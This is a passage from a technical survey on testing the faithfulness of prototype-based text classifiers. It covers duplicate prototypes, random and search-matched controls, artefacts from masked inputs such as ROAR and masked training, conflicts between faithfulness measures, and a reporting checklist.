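Both published text models that were checked for duplicate prototypes had them. In ProtoTEx, the prototypes had 17 distinct nearest sentences out of a possible 100 without normalised distances, and 88 with them. Das and colleagues explain that no term in their training loss keeps prototypes of the same class apart. With normalisation, almost every one of the 88 sentences was nearest to only one prototype, and macro F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.75.

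In proto-lm, the number of distinct prototypes depends on a training setting, *K*, which determines how many prototypes of its own class each training text pulls towards itself. Xie and colleagues trained models with 500 prototypes per class and seven values of *K*, and counted a prototype as unique if no other prototype had the same nearest training text. Uniqueness was highest when *K* was 1 and fell sharply as *K* rose, while accuracy rose slightly. A fall is expected at the extreme, because if every text pulls all 500 prototypes of its class, the pull alone would move them all to the class average.

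Accuracy does not show whether a model has duplicate prototypes. In proto-lm, it rose slightly as duplicates multiplied, but *ProtoSemImage* (2026) reports the opposite for a document classifier, whose accuracy on one dataset fell from 41.5 per cent with two prototypes per class to 22.0 with four and 15.2 with eight. Penalising close pairs of prototypes within a class during training raised the accuracy of the model with four prototypes per class to 37.9 per cent. These figures come from single training runs, but the differences are large.

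Prototypes that share a nearest training sentence may be duplicates, but they can also be far from one another if they lie outside the region occupied by the training texts. *MD-ProTector* (2026), on detecting machine-written text, tests a penalty that averages the positive cosine similarities between prototypes of the same class. The same average could serve as a measure of duplication, but it can miss a small group of duplicates, because 500 prototypes form 124,750 pairs and ten identical copies account for only 45 of them.

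A better test deletes prototypes that behave alike as a group instead of one at a time. The tester records every prototype's similarity score on a few hundred held-out texts, then groups prototypes whose scores rise and fall together and whose class weights favour the same class. The cut-off for grouping is arbitrary, so the results should cover several. In a linear layer without normalisation, a group's effect on the gap between class scores is the sum of its members' effects, so this control requires no new runs of the encoder. If the groups have much larger effects than their strongest members, the single deletions understated how much the classifier relies on what those prototypes share.

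The tester should not refit the final layer after deleting a prototype, because refitting tests whether the other prototypes can replace it, not how much the original classifier relied on it. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes Proto-RSet, a method for image classifiers that removes unwanted prototypes and looks for other class weights that preserve accuracy. In a skin cancer classifier with 21 prototypes, it could remove nine of ten unwanted ones without losing accuracy. After 25 new candidates were added, it removed all ten, along with nine candidates that focused on the background, and the remaining 27 prototypes matched the original accuracy. This shows that other prototypes could replace the removed ones, but the original classifier may still have relied heavily on them.

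### Random prototypes of the same class

Removing almost any prototype that supports the predicted class lowers that class's logit, whatever the sentence is about, so a drop means little without a fair comparison. In the proto-lm experiment, Xie and colleagues compared removing the most similar prototypes only with removing the least similar ones, which tend to belong to other classes.

An invented two-class model with 100 prototypes per class shows how much the choice of control matters. The predicted class's prototypes add 8.0 to the gap and the other class's prototypes subtract 2.0, leaving 6.0. The explanation displays five prototypes, which together add 0.60.

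| Five prototypes deleted | Average drop in the gap | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The five displayed | 0.60 | 10% |
| The five least similar | −0.05 | −0.8% |
| Five at random from all 200 | 0.15 | 2.5% |
| Five at random from the predicted class | 0.40 | 6.7% |

The displayed prototypes appear decisive when compared with the least similar ones. Their effect is four times that of five random prototypes from the whole model, but only one and a half times that of five random prototypes from their own class. The same-class comparison is the fair one because it holds constant both the number of prototypes and the class they support.

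The average drop in the gap for random sets is five times the average contribution of the class, so calculating it doesn't require sampling. Probabilities and changes of predicted class do require sampling, but a thousand random sets per text take very little compute. Sampling is also common in other fields. For instance, *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) compares its deletions with random ones matched in number.

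The random-prototype control can test a ranking by similarity or distance, because such a ranking can do worse than random. A ranking by effect on the gap can't fail this control or the deletion test, so statistical significance is uninformative there. The useful measure is how far the displayed prototypes exceed the random ones.

A stricter control is to delete the five prototypes displayed for another text with the same predicted class. If the drop is nearly as large as when the text's own prototypes are deleted, the explanation describes what the classifier uses to recognise that class in general and contains little about this particular text. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses an edge detector as a control alongside random rankings for a similar reason. An edge detector highlights the outlines in a picture without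 using the classifier, so an explanation of the classifier should outperform it.

Explanations found by searching need to be compared with a control that also searches. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) gave each method about the same computing budget, typically 1,000 passes through the classifier. The simplest method, random search, tried random sets of words and kept the best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. Only one method, which starts from random sets and improves them step by step, consistently did better.

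The word search by Fanconi and colleagues needs 155 encodings for a 20-word review. A matching control would encode the review 155 times, each time removing a random set of as many words as the search marked, and keep the set that lowers the similarity most. If removing the marked words lowers the similarity even more, the deletion order was a good way to search, whereas a comparison with one random set can show only that the search found influential words.

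### Masked text is unlike the training data

When a tester masks words and the predicted probability falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar form of the text, since the classifier was trained on whole sentences. A large drop when the tester masks random words is a sign that the unfamiliar form is contributing.

Hooker and colleagues showed how large the effect can be in image classification. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly. After they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each picture with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained a new network on pictures damaged in the same way, which reached 63.53 per cent. The damaged pictures still contained most of the information needed, but the original network couldn't use it.

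Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester ranks the pixels of every training and test picture with the explanation method, replaces the top-ranked share, trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. If the explanation is good, accuracy should fall steeply. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and found that many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

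Another check used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as useless features were removed, so the worst ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the features were gone and removal reached the informative ones.

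The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained model, not the original. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) makes this point, and Hooker and colleagues concede it, but they reply that if the retrained network loses accuracy, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original one as well. The objection is more serious for prototype classifiers, because retraining would also learn new prototypes, replacing the vectors and sentences in the explanation being tested.

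When a classifier is retrained on the edited texts, the choice of removed words can also reveal the correct label. Suppose the tester deletes the words that most support the correct label from a set of mixed film reviews. The positive reviews are left with their complaints and the negative ones with their praise. A new classifier could learn that complaints indicate a positive review and score well, and the explanation would appear to have missed the important words although it had found them.

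Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, formalise this problem and argue that it explains much of why popular methods score poorly under ROAR. Removing the highest-scoring features leaves behind those with negative scores, which are often informative and become more so once the others are gone. In their image example, they removed 90 per cent of the features and retrained the model. Accuracy was over 20 per cent higher when they kept the top-ranked features than when they removed them, as one would expect if the explanation had found useful features.

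They therefore propose keeping the top-ranked features and fine-tuning the existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Their fastest version updates only the classification head, the last stage of the network, and runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. In a prototype classifier, this would leave the encoder and the prototypes unchanged, which answers part of the objection. But the head contains the class weights, so fine-tuning it would change the contributions shown in the explanation.

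Contrary to the usual account, Hase and colleagues argue that the cause of the drop is clear for any one trained classifier, since the tester replaced some words and the prediction changed. The problem, in their view, is that the classifier never learned how to treat the replacement. They imagine a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask symbol, which never appeared in training, so the answer depends on the random starting weights and other settings. An explanation based on that answer would not reflect what the model learned from data, as readers expect it to. The argument also implies that erasure scores partly reflect chance if they differ widely between training runs with the same accuracy.

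The way words are removed also affects the result. Hase and colleagues removed random words from two datasets in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. Replacing words with the mask symbol and hiding them from the attention layers reduced accuracy least. Deleting words was up to 4.72 points worse, and replacing their vectors with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse. Averaging over plausible substitutes from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends generated substitutes as the principled fix for unnatural inputs, but adds that someone must then check the model that generates them.

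Hase and colleagues' preferred remedy is to include masked text in the original training. They added a copy of each training text with the same label but most of its words removed at random. Accuracy on whole texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and accuracy on masked texts improved by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness scores dropped, in one case from 55.78 to 31.62 for the same search method. Some of the original score was probably an artefact, but masked training also produces a somewhat different classifier, which may rely on more words at once.

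Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this idea by leaving half of each training batch whole and masking a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. On 16 datasets this didn't reduce accuracy on whole texts, although training took up to about twice as long. When every word was masked, a RoBERTa classifier trained only on whole texts did worse than always guessing the most common class. Training with masked texts removed this problem.

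Another control was a statistical test of whether masked texts still produced familiar activations inside the network. This test is necessary even after masked training, because masking the most important words isn't the same as masking random ones. With masked training, the texts consistently passed, except in a few datasets when every word was masked. Passing means only that the test found no difference, which doesn't prove that the texts are familiar to the network.

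Training on masked text suits a prototype text classifier better than ROAR, because the model tested is the one that makes the predictions. The designer has to fine-tune the encoder on masked text before learning the prototypes, projecting them and freezing everything. The tester can then mask words in an input or a prototype sentence, and the model will have seen similar text in training. A tester who can't change the training should replace the important words with the mask symbol, do the same to an equal number of random words as a control, and report both drops. The difference corrects only roughly for the effect of masking itself, since masking important words may make the text more unusual to the model than masking random ones.

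Deleting prototypes also gives the final layer unfamiliar inputs. For example, no real text could be close to one prototype and infinitely far from its near copy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* counts a test as valid only if the model's training covered the kind of change the test makes. By that standard, a deletion test is invalid if the model always had all its prototypes during training. This seems too strict for a linear layer, because its response to any set of scores is known exactly. The only open question is what a score of zero means. The requirement makes sense for the Prototype Transformer, where later layers process what remains after the deletion. Randomly switching prototypes off during training would meet it.

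### When the measures disagree

Even without these artefacts, two sound measures can rank explanations differently. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity with a single example. Infidelity checks the numbers an explanation attaches to each feature by averaging the squared difference between the drop predicted from them and the drop that occurs.

One example has four features, which could be four words in a review. The classifier gives the full text a score of 1. Three explanations rank the words differently, and each is best by a different measure.

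| Two top-ranked words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Second and third | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Third and fourth | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Tests that remove one word at a time can conflict with tests that remove several when words can stand in for each other, as "dull" and "boring" can in the same review. Removing the third word alone lowers the score by 0.10, and removing the fourth alone lowers it by 0.05, so an explanation that predicts single removals correctly ranks these two words last. Removing both lowers the score by 0.95.

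Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't conflict in this way over the prototypes of a two-class model without a bias. Infidelity adds no information there either, because a list of the contributions to the gap always has an infidelity of zero. Reporting all three measures on the prototypes of such a model therefore gives only one finding.

Measures can also disagree about which method is better. In the experiments by Hase and colleagues, LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness for questions about multi-sentence passages, 39.75 to 35.29, but lost on sufficiency, −5.20 to −7.42, where lower is better, so either method could be called more faithful. ProtoSurE's lead over its baselines also depended on the measure. Sun (2026) concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single measure is enough for every task.

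Shanklin and colleagues sort eight measures into three families, according to whether an explanation is meant to predict the size of each effect, identify what the prediction depended on, or identify what was enough to produce it. They use the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, which states the main reasons for the rejection, to show how an explanation's purpose can narrow the choice of measure.

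Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent loan inquiries add 2.5. One common method assigns 2 each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The split is reasonable for dividing up responsibility but unhelpful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

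Someone who plans to remove a misleading prototype needs comprehensiveness, which measures what would change without it. Sufficiency is the right measure for checking whether three displayed sentences fairly summarise the evidence. Testers should choose a measure before they see the results, because with seven available it is easy to find one that favours a new method.

### A reporting checklist

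Many doubts about the published tests come from missing details that would have taken a line or two to report. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a checklist for explanations that score input features, and the table below is a similar checklist for removal tests on prototypes. The last column gives example entries for an invented classifier with 200 prototypes.

| Item | What to report | Example |
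|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the explanation is supposed to show, and why the measure fits | These five prototypes were necessary for the prediction (comprehensiveness) |
| What was removed, and how | Prototypes, sentences or words; what replaced them; what stayed fixed | All class weights of the prototype set to zero, with no normalisation and no bypass |
| Ranking rule | Similarity, contribution or effect on the gap; signed or absolute | Effect on the gap to the runner-up, supporting prototypes only |
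| Scale | Logit, gap or probability, with the starting value | Drop in probability from an average of 0.91, and drop in the gap |
| Number removed | A count as well as a percentage, and how many a reader sees | 1, 3 and 5 of 200; readers see 5 |
| Controls | Random sets of the same size and class, groups of near copies, and random words if words were masked | 1,000 random sets of five from the predicted class; 31 groups of near copies |
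| Flips | Share of texts whose predicted class changed, for the test and each control | 14% for displayed prototypes, 9% for random ones |
| Uncertainty | Variation across texts and across training runs | 95% intervals over 1,000 texts and five training runs |

The ranking rule has to specify whether it keeps the sign of each word's effect, because this can change a score several times over. On SST2, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used a scale on which 100 means that performance falls immediately to its level with every word masked. Ranking words by the effect of removing each one scored 171 with signs and 55 without. Signed rankings can exceed 100 because removing the supporting words first leaves the opposing words, which push the classifier towards the wrong label. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), on detecting dementia from transcripts, runs its tests with both kinds of ranking, which is sensible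 when the purpose of the test doesn't determine which kind to use.

Uncertainty comes from both the choice of test texts and the training run, and resampling the texts captures only the first. A classifier retrained from a different random start learns different prototypes, and its explanations may be better or worse. Hase and colleagues trained ten models per dataset and resampled both the texts and the models to compute their intervals. For a prototype classifier, the tester can't match individual prototypes between training runs, so the interval has to describe a summary such as the flip rate or the average drop in the gap.
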